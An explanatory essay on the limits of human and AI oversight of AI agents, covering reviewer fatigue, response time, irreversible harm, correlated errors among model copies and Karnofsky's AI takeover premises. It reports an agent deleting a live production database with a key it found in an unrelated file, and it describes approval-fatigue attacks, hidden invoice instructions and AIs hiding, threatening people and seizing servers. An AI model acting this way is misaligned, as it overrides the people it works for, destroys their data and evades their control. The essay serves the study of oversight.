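*C* is the number of reviews the reviewer can do before starting to tire. Up to that point they catch every dangerous action. Each further review reduces their chance of catching one by two percentage points, down to a minimum of 20%. If *C* is 25, for example, the reviewer catches 60% of dangerous actions after 45 reviews and 20% after 65.

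Turan applied this formula to 125 actions by coding agents. An AI model gave each action a risk score, and the guard referred every action above a chosen threshold to the simulated reviewer. With a lower threshold, the guard let fewer dangerous actions through without review, but the reviewer tired sooner. Turan found that at the safest threshold, the guard always referred some but not all actions.

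| Reviews before tiring (*C*) | Safest share of actions to refer | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the guard refers everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

This simulation used no human reviewers. Turan chose the formula instead of fitting it to data, and says that the result follows from assuming that reviewers tire. The percentages would be different in practice, partly because two-thirds of the 125 actions were dangerous, far more than in ordinary use. The simulated reviewer is also much too good. Anthropic's testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, below the 20% that Turan's reviewer still catches when exhausted. The simulation shows that more review can reduce safety, but finding out when it does would require measuring how quickly real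 reviewers tire.

An attacker could exploit fatigue by hiding one malicious action among many harmless ones. In Turan's simulation, with *C* set at 25, the attack succeeded 40% of the time after 50 harmless actions when the guard referred 88% of routine actions to the reviewer. When the guard referred only 26%, the reviewer stayed fresh for about 100 harmless actions, after which the attack began to work. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that Google DeepMind expects attacks designed to cause approval fatigue and attacks that use harmless-looking summaries to win a reviewer's trust.

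### How overseers lose their skill

Reviewers can lose the skill to judge the work, and unlike fatigue, this can't be fixed with rest. In *Ironies of automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that automation takes away the practice operators need while leaving them to handle the cases where it fails. These are often the hardest cases. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply the argument to AI agents and summarise it as "oversight degrades the overseer".

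An accountant who used to prepare accounts and now only approves them has fewer chances to practise. After a few years, the accountant may no longer notice an odd entry. A new accountant who has only ever approved an AI system's work may never learn to notice one. A capability gap can therefore open even if the AI never improves, because an overseer who was as good as the AI at first may gradually become worse.

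Poor review could also make future AI systems harder to oversee. Mitchell and colleagues warn that developers may treat users' approvals as evidence of good work and train on them. If tired users approve whatever is easy to skim, this training could reward confident summaries that leave out awkward details.

The evidence for lasting loss of skill is weaker than the evidence for inattention. Much of the evidence on skill loss comes from studies of people who use AI for their own work, such as writing essays, and from developers' accounts of their experience. Mitchell and colleagues respond to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines by noting that a search engine only returns results for a person to judge, while an agent takes actions and the person has to follow a plan as it unfolds. This difference is a good reason to expect adaptation to be harder,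 but it doesn't show that people can't adapt.

Employers can at least find out whether their reviewers are getting worse. Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors in an agent's work and counting how many the reviewer catches, much as Anthropic's study did. They also recommend that reviewers regularly do the underlying task without AI, and take turns so that nobody spends too long approving an agent's work.

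### Interrupting instead of approving

The best evidence against this pessimistic view comes from how people use Claude Code on their own projects. In its February 2026 study of agent autonomy, Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for those with around 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn is one stretch of work by the agent before it stops. Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversee the agent, but have switched from approving each step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong.

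This may well be a better use of their attention. Someone who no longer has to answer dozens of routine prompts can concentrate on whether the work as a whole is going in the right direction. Over the last months of 2025, Anthropic staff went from intervening an average of 5.4 times per session to 3.3, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The agent also stopped to ask questions more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it.

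However, the study didn't measure how many harmful actions the interruptions prevented. In 32% of interruptions, users were adding missing information or correcting the agent, and in 17% they stopped it because it was slow, stuck or doing too much. Others had already got the help they needed. People who stay for 750 sessions may also have been more attentive from the start. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* is more sceptical, concluding from the same figures that experienced users give agents more freedom without intervening much more often. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes public measures of how well AI companies oversee their agents' actions, which may provide better evidence.

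The developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed in mid-2025 rarely watched their agents at work. They gave the agents small tasks and reviewed the results, and some noticed trouble only because an agent was taking unusually long. They also found it hard to correct an agent partway through, and one developer preferred to stop it and start again with a better prompt.

Interrupting agents also takes more people as the number of agents grows. The median turn in Anthropic's study lasted about 45 seconds. If 500 agents each finished a turn every 45 seconds, they would finish 40,000 an hour, and interrupting 9% of them would mean 3,600 interruptions. At a minute each, that would keep 60 people busy, not counting time spent watching. This is far fewer than the 167 reviewers needed to approve 10,000 requests an hour, but the agents no longer wait for permission, so an interruption can't prevent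 what they have already done.

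## How much damage is done before anyone can respond

How much an agent has done by the time someone interrupts it depends on how fast it works and how long the interruption takes. If harmful actions continue at a steady rate, then

harm before the stop = harmful actions per minute × harm per action × response time.

Response time runs from the first harmful action until the harmful actions stop. It includes the time people take to detect the problem, decide what to do and stop the actions.

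Suppose 1,000 agents each make one bad change a minute to a company's records, and the company takes 45 minutes to stop them. They make 45,000 bad changes. A human clerk who handled ten records an hour and got every one wrong would make about eight in the same time. To limit the agents to eight, the company would have to stop them within half a second, which is too little time for a person to read an alert, let alone decide whether it is a false alarm.

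None of this depends on how clever the agents are. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) likewise argues that systems well short of superhuman can be hard to control if people deploy them widely enough or connect them to important decisions. Some of the best evidence comes from older automation that was far less capable than a person.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital was a US stockbroker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012 it lost more than $460 million because of a botched software update. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, describes what went wrong.

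Knight used an automated router to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to the exchanges. In late July a technician installed new code on only seven of the router's eight servers. The eighth still contained Power Peg, an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on, so on the eighth server it started Power Peg. The function was supposed to stop once it had filled a customer's order, but in 2005 Knight had moved the part of the program that counted the shares and had not retested Power Peg afterward. Power Peg therefore kept trading and turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades.

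That is about 89,000 trades a minute for 45 minutes, at an average loss of $115 each. A reviewer looking at any one trade would probably have seen nothing alarming, but together the trades lost about $10 million a minute.

Knight could have detected the fault before trading began. From 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned Power Peg, but Knight hadn't designed them as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. When the market opened at 9:30, senior staff noticed a large position building in one account. They couldn't quickly tell where it came from, because the account held trades from several sources. Their monitoring tool also lagged when trading was heavy, and it didn't show the account's limit.

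Knight had no procedure for such an incident, so its engineers looked for the fault while the router went on trading. According to the SEC, they made things worse when they tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. More orders then set off Power Peg on those servers too.

The account had a limit of $2 million, but no software enforced it. Knight ended up with unwanted positions worth about $6.65 billion. If they grew at a steady rate, they would have passed $2 million in about one second. An automatic stop at that limit could have prevented almost all of the loss, even if no one knew the cause. Knight already had automatic shutdowns for some of its other trading.

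### A five-second pause

Two years earlier, an automatic stop had worked during the flash crash of 6 May 2010, when US share prices plunged and recovered within minutes. The SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates futures markets, found in a joint report that a mutual fund company had used a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts worth about $4.1 billion. E-Mini contracts are futures that follow the S&P 500 share index. The program aimed to sell at a rate equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-speed trading firms bought contracts and rapidly resold them to one another, which raised the volume, so the program sold faster. The price fell by more than 5% in less than five minutes.

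The exchange's computers then paused trading in E-Minis for five seconds, because further trades could have pushed the price outside a preset range. When trading resumed, the price steadied and began to recover. CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange, credits the pause with giving traders time to enter, change or cancel orders. The timing fits this explanation, although the company has an interest in praising its own safeguard and a single crash can't show what would have happened without a pause.

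The pause didn't depend on anyone understanding the crash. People were still arguing about the causes years later, and in 2015 US authorities alleged that a London trader's fake sell orders had also contributed.

FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that an advisory committee thought the five-second pause had worked well on 6 May 2010 but might be too short after major news. Buyers that day only had to see that the price had fallen too far, but after the outbreak of a war they would also have to work out what the shares were now worth.

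### Robodebt and the slow decision to stop

Staff at Knight wanted to stop the harm but didn't know how, whereas in Australia the people in charge didn't stop a harmful automated system for more than four years. In 2015 the government began a scheme, now widely called Robodebt, to recover supposed overpayments of welfare benefits. It relied on income averaging, which spreads a person's annual income evenly across the year's fortnights.

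Suppose someone earns A$26,000 in six months of work, then loses the job and claims benefits for the next six months. Averaging assigns them A$1,000 of income in every fortnight of the year. They appear to have had undeclared earnings while on benefits, so the scheme may demand repayment of money they were entitled to.

For years before Robodebt, the welfare department compared its records with tax data and treated a mismatch as a reason to investigate. An officer would check the file, contact the recipient and, if necessary, ask employers for details. Officers reviewed about 20,000 files a year, chosen as the most likely to involve overpayments. Robodebt removed much of this human checking, and the number of reviews rose to about 20,000 a week. The added reviews were also less likely to find real overpayments. The official inquiry concluded, in passages quoted by Self-Employed Australia,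 that the earlier reviews had probably already found most of them.

That inquiry, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, reported in 2023 that the government's use of averaging was neither accurate nor lawful. Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude* puts the unlawful debts at A$1.73 billion, raised against more than 400,000 people between July 2015 and November 2019. That averages about A$34,000 every 45 minutes, a tiny fraction of the rate at which Knight lost money, but the total was larger because the response took so long.

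Detecting the problem took very little of that time. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that the scheme continued despite several inquiries and many tribunal decisions against averaging. Each of those decisions dealt with one person's debt and left the rule in place for everyone else. In the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, a later government accuses its predecessor's ministers of having "dismissed or ignored" repeated warnings. The accusation comes from political opponents, but the tribunal decisions confirm that officials had plenty of warning. The scheme ended only after the Federal Court found it unlawful in late 2019.

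Better monitoring would have done little to shorten those four years, because the delay was in deciding. The same could happen with AI agents. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that regulators who only occasionally monitor agents lack the tools to intervene in what the agents do. Robodebt suggests that even with those tools, regulators would need the authority to halt a whole system instead of correcting one case at a time.

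### Harm that a stop or a rollback can't undo

The Australian government later reversed part of the harm. It settled a class action and reduced to zero every debt based on averaging, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview by APRA, the country's financial regulator. But the commission also heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices.

An action is reversible if someone can restore the earlier situation before the loss does lasting damage. A slow response to reversible actions leaves more to repair, whereas a single irreversible action can do all the harm before anyone can stop it.

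An AI agent came close to doing this on 24 April 2026 at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that the agent, the coding tool Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, had a problem with a login credential while working in a test version of the software. It tried to fix the problem by deleting some stored data, using a digital key it had found in an unrelated file. The data turned out to be the company's live customer database, and the agent deleted it in nine seconds, apparently along with the backups. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, contacted the cloud provider, Railway, within ten minutes, but the deletion had already finished.

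Railway already had a safeguard against this kind of mistake, but only for people using its website. In Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, a Railway employee explains that customers who deleted data there had 48 hours to undo the deletion. The agent sent its command through Railway's interface for software, where deletion was immediate. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to that interface and to backups.

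Railway also recovered the data in the end. In the meantime, PocketOS had a 30-hour outage, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*. Some rental firms couldn't find the bookings of customers who had come to collect their cars, and restoring the database later didn't help those customers.

In October 2026 an AI agent reportedly wiped the finished season of a Swedish television show from a production server. The premiere had to be postponed and "hundreds of days" of work were lost, according to TechRadar's *AI agent reportedly wipes entire season of Swedish TV show before premiere*. A month earlier, Claude Code allegedly deleted a developer's files at an average of 466 a second, according to TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds*. At that rate, a developer who stopped it after ten seconds would still have lost more than 4,600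 files. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* traces the loss to a type of link that makes a folder stored in one place appear in another.

Successfully stopping a system may still leave a great deal of harm to deal with. When Knight's router stopped sending orders, the company still held billions of dollars' worth of shares it didn't want, and the size of its loss depended on the prices it could sell them for. Its trades had also moved share prices, so other investors had already paid too much or received too little.

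A rollback, which returns a system to an earlier state, can also fail. Backups don't help if the agent can delete them along with the original, and an old backup lacks everything added since. Before Railway recovered PocketOS's data, the latest usable backup was three months old. Restoring an earlier version of a program can also bring back an earlier fault, as happened when Knight's engineers removed the new code from the seven working servers.

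### Can a fast system be stopped just as fast?

Software can react in a fraction of a second, so a faster automatic stop is enough for a faster AI system when people can describe the harm in advance as something software can measure. The futures exchange had set a price range, and Knight had set a limit on its account, though it never connected that limit to the router. Neither safeguard required software to work out why something had gone wrong.

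Harm is much harder to catch when it looks like normal work. The 1,000 agents making 1,000 bad changes a minute might also be making 50,000 good ones. A cap on total changes wouldn't separate the bad from the good, so lowering it would mostly stop useful work. Under Robodebt, software could easily have detected that reviews had risen about fiftyfold, but officials wanted that increase. To see the harm, someone had to understand that an average doesn't reliably show what a person earned in a particular fortnight, and that the law required better evidence.

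The command that deleted PocketOS's database was ordinary too. Abdelwahab says Railway's system treated it like any other authorised request. To recognise the mistake, a reviewer would have needed to know what PocketOS had asked the agent to do and what the database was for. Another AI system can sometimes make that judgement before an action runs, as in Claude Code's auto mode, but it will miss some harmful actions.

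A delay like Railway's helps even when no software can recognise the harm, because it gives people time to do so. It works well for deleting a live database, since customers complain almost immediately, but less well for small errors in thousands of records, which may go unnoticed until long after the 48 hours are over. Some actions also lose their value if delayed. A broker can't hold a customer's trade for two days, and an agent can't hold its answers to urgent questions that long.

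## Why copies of one model fail together and whether they could act together

Having a second AI check an agent's action before the action runs helps only if the checker notices what the agent missed. If the checker is another copy of the same model, it may well miss the same thing, because both copies have the same weights. Errors that several copies or models tend to make on the same cases are called correlated errors.

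People also make the same mistakes as each other. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper about AI that writes, defends and tests software, describes an experiment by the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson. Programmers working separately wrote programs to the same specification, and the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than would be expected by chance, because people with similar training make similar mistakes on the same hard parts of a problem. Copies of one model have identical training, so if one copy writes a program and another tests it, the tester is likely to miss the writer's mistakes.

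### One forged invoice and ten thousand clerks

Suppose a forger sends the same fake invoice to ten thousand human clerks, each with a 1% chance of paying it. If the clerks decide independently, about 100 pay. Ten thousand identical AI clerks would also make 100 payments on average, but there is a 99% chance that none of them pays and a 1% chance that they all do.

The forger can exploit this by trying many designs. If each new design has a 1% chance of fooling the model, the forger has a 63% chance of finding one that works within 100 attempts, and a 95% chance within 300. That design then works on all ten thousand clerks. Anyone can usually rent access to the same model, so the forger may not have to contact the company while testing, whereas testing designs on a human bookkeeper would mean sending them to the firm.

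Real copies aren't quite this uniform. They have different instructions, and the software that runs them usually picks each word partly at random, so an invoice may fool one copy and not another.

Many companies also use the same few models. Competing firms that rely on one underlying model make correlated errors. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) calls this algorithmic monoculture, a term from work by Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a study of insurance for AI agents, estimates that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together hold 80% of the market, and warns that a flaw at one of them could quickly reach every application built on its models. Each company offers several families of models that fail in different ways, which reduces this risk. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that the same models now support healthcare, finance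 and education, so one fault could cause harm in all three at once.

Firms that screen job applicants with language models can all reject the same people. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) simulated up to 20 firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same kind of job. If 20 firms had ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% would have had no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% had none. If every firm used the same model and got the same ranking, the figure would be 75%. Some of these applicants were no doubt a poor fit for the job, so not every shared rejection is a mistake. But when firms share a model, an applicant it wrongly rejects gains little by applying to the other firms.

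### What a hundred checkers are worth

A simple formula shows how much correlation reduces the value of extra checkers. Let *r* be the average correlation between two checkers' errors. It is 0 if their errors coincide only as often as chance would predict, and 1 if they always coincide. Then *n* checkers are worth about as much as

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent ones. The formula comes from survey statistics, and researchers usually credit it to Leslie Kish's 1965 textbook. If one checker's error has variance *v*, the average error of *n* independent checkers has variance *v*/*n*. Correlation multiplies that variance by 1 + (*n* − 1)*r*, which is the same as dividing the number of checkers by that amount.

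With a correlation *r* of 0.5, 100 checkers are worth 1.98 independent ones, and a million are worth barely more, because no number of checkers can be worth more than 1/*r* independent ones. Even with a correlation of 0.1, 100 checkers are worth only about nine.

For copies of one model, the correlation can be far higher than 0.5. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, collected 2.5 million answers from 15 open models to 529 questions that called for a rough numerical estimate. The errors in two answers from the same model correlated at 0.906, so 30 copies were worth 1.1 independent ones. Averaging the answers of 30 copies reduced error by a median of only 1.7% relative to a single copy. The reduction would have been 74 to 79% if the copies' errors had cancelled out on each question.

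The copies' answers varied at random around each model's typical answer. Averaging removed that variation but couldn't correct the typical answer, which was often badly wrong. Letting the copies discuss a question for three rounds moved their answers 93% closer together but didn't reduce the error they shared. An overseer who saw thirty copies converge on a number might take their agreement as evidence that the number was right.

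These models were small and the questions were hard. A single copy was wrong by a factor of more than 100 on 30% to 63% of them, depending on the model. Errors could be correlated differently among copies of a more capable model paying routine invoices. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) nonetheless assumes a correlation near one for the failures of agents built on the same model. If so, a bank can't treat a thousand such agents as a thousand separate risks that will partly cancel out.

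### Different models make many of the same mistakes

Models from different developers are less alike than copies, but still much more alike than one might expect. Kim and colleagues found that when two models both answered a question incorrectly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on Helm, a public set of test results covering 71 models. Picking at random among the three wrong options would have produced a match 33% of the time. In a larger set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company or with the same architecture matched more often, but even after allowing for this, Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models had more of their errors in common.

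Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached a similar conclusion with a different measure. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will agree on at least 81% of questions by chance, so plain agreement makes accurate models look more alike than they are. Their measure, CAPA, corrects for this:

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

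The similarity score counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement, and it uses the probability a model gives to every option instead of only its top choice. A score of 0 means two models agree no more than independent models of the same accuracy would. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. Similarity scores were higher among more accurate models.

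Goel and colleagues also tested whether models favor similar models when marking their work. Nine models judged answers without an answer key, and all nine gave higher marks to models more like themselves. The correlation between marks and similarity averaged 0.84. Accurate models tend to resemble accurate judges, which explains part of this, but a correlation of 0.35 to 0.65 remained after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, one of Alibaba's Qwen models judged a smaller Qwen model to be right 71% of the time and a Llama model only 67%, although the Llama model did better on a version of the test with known answers. The study found an association and measured similarity using multiple-choice questions, so it can't establish that similarity caused the generous marks.

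Work from 2026 has extended these results to newer models and other tasks. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) asked nine models from seven developers whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. Together, the nine models gave as much information as 2.2 independent judges. When they all agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same accuracy would have been unanimously wrong about 0.02% of the time. The panel did no better than its best member. Changing the wording of the prompt made almost no difference, and asking the models to reason step by step made their errors slightly more alike.

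Kohli estimates that panels of people would be equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent judges. This comparison slightly favors people, because it assumes panels of ten and the right answer was defined by the majority vote of the same people. But the gap between people and models also appears in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that the errors of models from three leading companies correlated at 0.77 across 568 forecasts, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. By Kish's formula, the three models were equivalent to 1.2 independent forecasters, whereas three people would be equivalent to between 1.9 and 2.5.

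Newer models still make correlated errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judge which of two responses was better. Each was right more than 90% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and all three were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have been. Among ten much weaker open models, the correlation was only about 0.2. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) likewise found that two highly capable models from different companies behaved more alike in simulated financial markets than two weak models from the same company.

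The cause of these shared errors is uncertain. Hossain and colleagues found that adjusting for question difficulty barely changed the correlation between leading models' errors on their main test, so hard questions seem to explain little of it. Mistakes in the answer key may explain more. If three models all give the right answer to a question with a wrong key, the test counts three matching errors. This would matter most for the strongest models, which make few real errors. Similar training text is another plausible cause, as is the common practice of training small models on the output of large ones. *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (2026) warns that this practice can pass the large model's weaknesses to the small ones unnoticed.

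Panels can still be useful. *SynthAVE* (2026) reports that 21 judges for product listings, made by combining several models with several prompts, were equivalent to only 2.6 independent judges, but the panel was more accurate than any single judge. A majority vote can also be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5% correctly. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but on average 87% of the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer, so they often outvoted the models that were right.

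Kish's formula can also understate the risk that every checker fails on the same case, because it uses only the average correlation between pairs. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 67 models from 21 developers on mathematics problems. All 67 failed on 5.2% of the problems, while a statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted 2.3%. The 5.2% is only 17 problems, so the size of the gap is uncertain. But Chen also proves that pairwise correlations can't determine how often all the models fail together, which a company needs to know if it relies on many models to catch a disastrous error.

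### Two approvals from one model

Many firms require two people to approve a large payment. The rule guards against mistakes, because the second person may notice what the first missed, and against theft, because a dishonest employee needs an accomplice.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two checkers both accept something false. If they wrongly accept false claims at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and their errors have correlation *r*, both accept a false claim with probability

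*p*₁*p*₂ + *r*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

Suppose each approver accepts 10% of bad payments. Out of 1,000 bad payments, a single approver would let 100 through. The table shows how many would get past two approvers.

| Correlation between the approvers' errors | Independent approvers they are worth | Bad payments that both approve, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 1.7 | 28 |
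| 0.5 | 1.3 | 55 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 91 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 100 |

If two copies' approvals of payments have a correlation of 0.9, roughly what Fortuna and Bertalanič measured for estimates, the second copy stops only nine of every 100 bad payments that the first lets through. The company's records would still show two approvals for every payment.

The approvers' accuracy matters as well as their independence. In tests of 15 open models, Gorbett and colleagues found that pairing models from different families made their errors less correlated but hardly changed how often both accepted a false claim. About half of those cases would have happened even if the errors had been independent.

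An overseer can sometimes detect a shared error without knowing the right answer. For example, if two models both accept that 61 is smaller than 72 and that 61 is larger than 72, both must be wrong about one of the statements. But if both reject the true statement and accept the false one, their answers are consistent, and the overseer can't distinguish them from correct answers this way.

Two copies are also a weak guard against deliberate wrongdoing. An outsider who wants to corrupt two employees has to approach each of them, and either might report it. But if an invoice contains hidden instructions that manipulate the first copy, the second may follow them too when it reads the same invoice. Similarly, if training has left a model with a tendency to conceal its mistakes, a copy that reviews another copy's work may let a concealed mistake pass, even though the two have never communicated.

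### Repairing every copy at once

Shared weights also make some errors easier to find and fix. If a firm finds that its human clerks misread a form, it has to retrain each of them, and some will forget. With AI clerks, the firm can change the instructions all the copies receive, or the developer can replace the weights, and every copy changes by the next day. A company also learns a lot about the other 9,999 copies by testing one thoroughly, whereas it learns little about its other employees by testing one of them.

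An error that the copies share does more damage before anyone acts, but it recurs so often that even a small sample of payments will almost certainly include it. Reviewers still have to recognise the error, and they can't rely on the same model to look for it.

A repair doesn't always reach every copy. A developer can't change the weights of an open model that people have already downloaded, and fixing a large model doesn't fix smaller models that learned the same flaw from it. A change to a widely used model can also cause new problems for many businesses at once.

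### Karnofsky's five premises

Copies can make the same errors without working together. *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* asks what would happen if human-level AI systems did work together, against people. Holden Karnofsky's argument comes down to five premises:

1. **Parity.** An AI can do more or less any intellectual work that a person could do remotely from a computer.
2. **Population.** Hundreds of millions of these AIs are running, and the money they earn and the research they do allow even more to run.
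3. **Hostile aims.** The AIs share the aim of taking power from people.
4. **Coordination.** They cooperate with one another, including with AIs that belong to other companies.
5. **Safety from shutdown.** They obtain somewhere to run where people can't, or won't, switch them off.

Karnofsky concludes that if all five hold, the AIs could kill, enslave or confine everyone, even if none of them is cleverer than a talented person. He compares them to a huge population of highly skilled people on another planet trying to bring down civilisation over the internet.

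Karnofsky doesn't argue for the third premise. He asks readers to suppose that people build hostile AI systems "for some weird reason", and leaves why this might happen to later essays. His conclusion therefore depends on that assumption, but he still finds the conclusion worrying because very few things could end civilisation if they tried.

Karnofsky gives the most detail on the fifth premise. Most AIs would run in a few large data centres, which people could switch off or attack, so the AIs would have to behave well while their numbers grew. Meanwhile, they might persuade or threaten people into becoming allies who would rent property and servers for them. They might also break into a company's systems and make it look as though its servers were still doing the company's work. Once they had a secure base, they could earn money and develop weapons there until people hesitated to attack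 the base. He calls these scenarios speculative and offers them only as examples.

### Would AIs with rival owners cooperate?

Karnofsky argues that a balance of power among the many companies and governments that will have AI protects people from an AI takeover only if the AIs stay on their owners' sides. If the AIs have more in common with each other than with people, he says, the outcome depends on the total strength of AIs compared with that of people.

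Critics doubt that the AIs would have so much in common. A company wants its AIs to serve the company, and it will probably use other AIs to watch them. Even hostile AIs would have trouble trusting AIs they don't know. An AI at one bank can't inspect the weights of an AI at another, while each bank can inspect the weights of its own AIs. If the AIs make plans by email, overseers can read the emails, or pose as an AI and ask about the plans. Most of the methods that would help AIs trust each other would also help people find out what the AIs intend.

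Critics reply that nobody has shown that such oversight will work and that companies in a race may not spend much on it. A watcher built from the same model as the AI it watches may also share its blind spots, as with the two approvers.

Copies of one model might need little communication to act together. *How Deadly Will Roughly-Human-Level AGI Be?* imagines a large group of "ems", human minds copied into computers, and suggests that they might coordinate extraordinarily well because their values would be identical. A copy could also predict what the others would do by considering what it would do itself, so an overseer would have no messages to read.

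But identical values don't guarantee cooperation. Two copies of a selfish person would both want the last seat in a lifeboat. Two copies of an AI that is loyal to whoever employs it would work against each other if their employers competed. Copies would find it easy to cooperate only if they wanted the same outcome for the world, whoever brought it about. Overseers can also try to predict how copies will behave by putting a thousand of them in a staged situation, although this fails if the copies can tell that it is staged.

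Critics in the discussion of *How Deadly Will Roughly-Human-Level AGI Be?* object that AIs that think much faster than people and coordinate perfectly are no longer human-level in any useful sense, because together they would amount to a superintelligence. This is a fair criticism of arguments that assume perfect coordination, since no group of people has ever coordinated perfectly.

### Dependence on people

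Some critics accept that the AIs might want power but think they would be too dependent on people to take it. Even AIs slightly more able than people would need someone to maintain power stations, replace broken machines and make new chips. AIs caught trying to take power could lose everything, so these critics argue that a sensible AI would not try.

Defenders of the argument reply that AIs could pay or persuade people to do physical work. The AIs also wouldn't need to replace the whole economy immediately, since existing chips and solar panels would keep working for years. Critics answer that even a minimal robot economy, with mines, lorries and a factory that makes more robots, would need many thousands of capable robots, and perhaps a million. The two sides disagree partly about what AIs would have to achieve. AIs would need a robot economy to survive without people, but not to gain a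 great deal of power among them. Hidden copies could, for example, misuse a company's computers or interfere with the training of its next model.

A group of AIs that waited for better robots would also be taking a risk, because people would go on building other AIs, which might have different aims and report or defeat the first group. Karnofsky expects some warning signs but isn't confident that people would act on them in time. He points out that in civil wars and revolutions, people can go from peace to fighting very quickly once they see a chance of winning.

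### Managing millions of workers

A company that suddenly had a million extra workers would struggle to divide up the work, decide who reports to whom and stop the workers getting in each other's way. With AI workers, this problem may not last long, because companies will probably add them gradually, other AIs can supervise them, and some kinds of research divide easily into separate projects.

The AIs would face the same difficulty if they tried to organise a revolt. Hundreds of millions of conspirators would need some way to settle disagreements and direct each other's work, probably something like a government. People could then try to find and disrupt it. A few thousand copies could carry out a plan much more easily than hundreds of millions could, but Karnofsky's argument relies on large numbers to make up for the lack of superhuman ability.

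### Can safe copies make an unsafe whole?

Critics of AI companies' safety plans sometimes argue that a large group of AIs could be dangerous even if each copy is safe. A single human-level researcher working at normal speed can't do much harm while colleagues are watching. Thousands of fast copies might together pursue something that none would pursue alone, and testing one copy wouldn't reveal this.

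Others answer that adding copies increases the amount of work done but does little to improve its quality. OpenAI made GPT-4 by training a new model, not by running many copies of GPT-3 together, and large companies get more done than individuals without becoming superintelligent. It is also unclear why a group of harmless copies would start cooperating on a harmful goal.

The first view is right about harm in general. In the flash crash of 2010, trading programs drove prices down by reacting to one another, although none was designed to cause a crash. Similarly, ten thousand clerks might all pay the same forged invoice, and testing one clerk with ordinary invoices would not have revealed the problem. But these are examples of groups that fail, and Karnofsky's argument depends on a group that plans and adapts when people resist. Correlated errors and market crashes don't show that harmless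 copies would form such a group.

### Which premises have evidence

The first two premises have the most evidence. However, AI systems still fall short of professionals at many of the tasks needed to run a secret base, and estimates of how many copies could run vary enormously.

The research on correlated errors bears on only half of the third premise, that copies would share the same aims. If training had given one copy of a model hostile aims, the other copies would probably have them too, since they have the same weights, and a company couldn't dismiss that copy as an isolated case. But the research doesn't suggest that the aims would be hostile, and the studies of different models compared their answers to questions, not their goals. Some critics think AIs may be less ambitious than people, because human evolution rewarded the pursuit of power and AI training may not.

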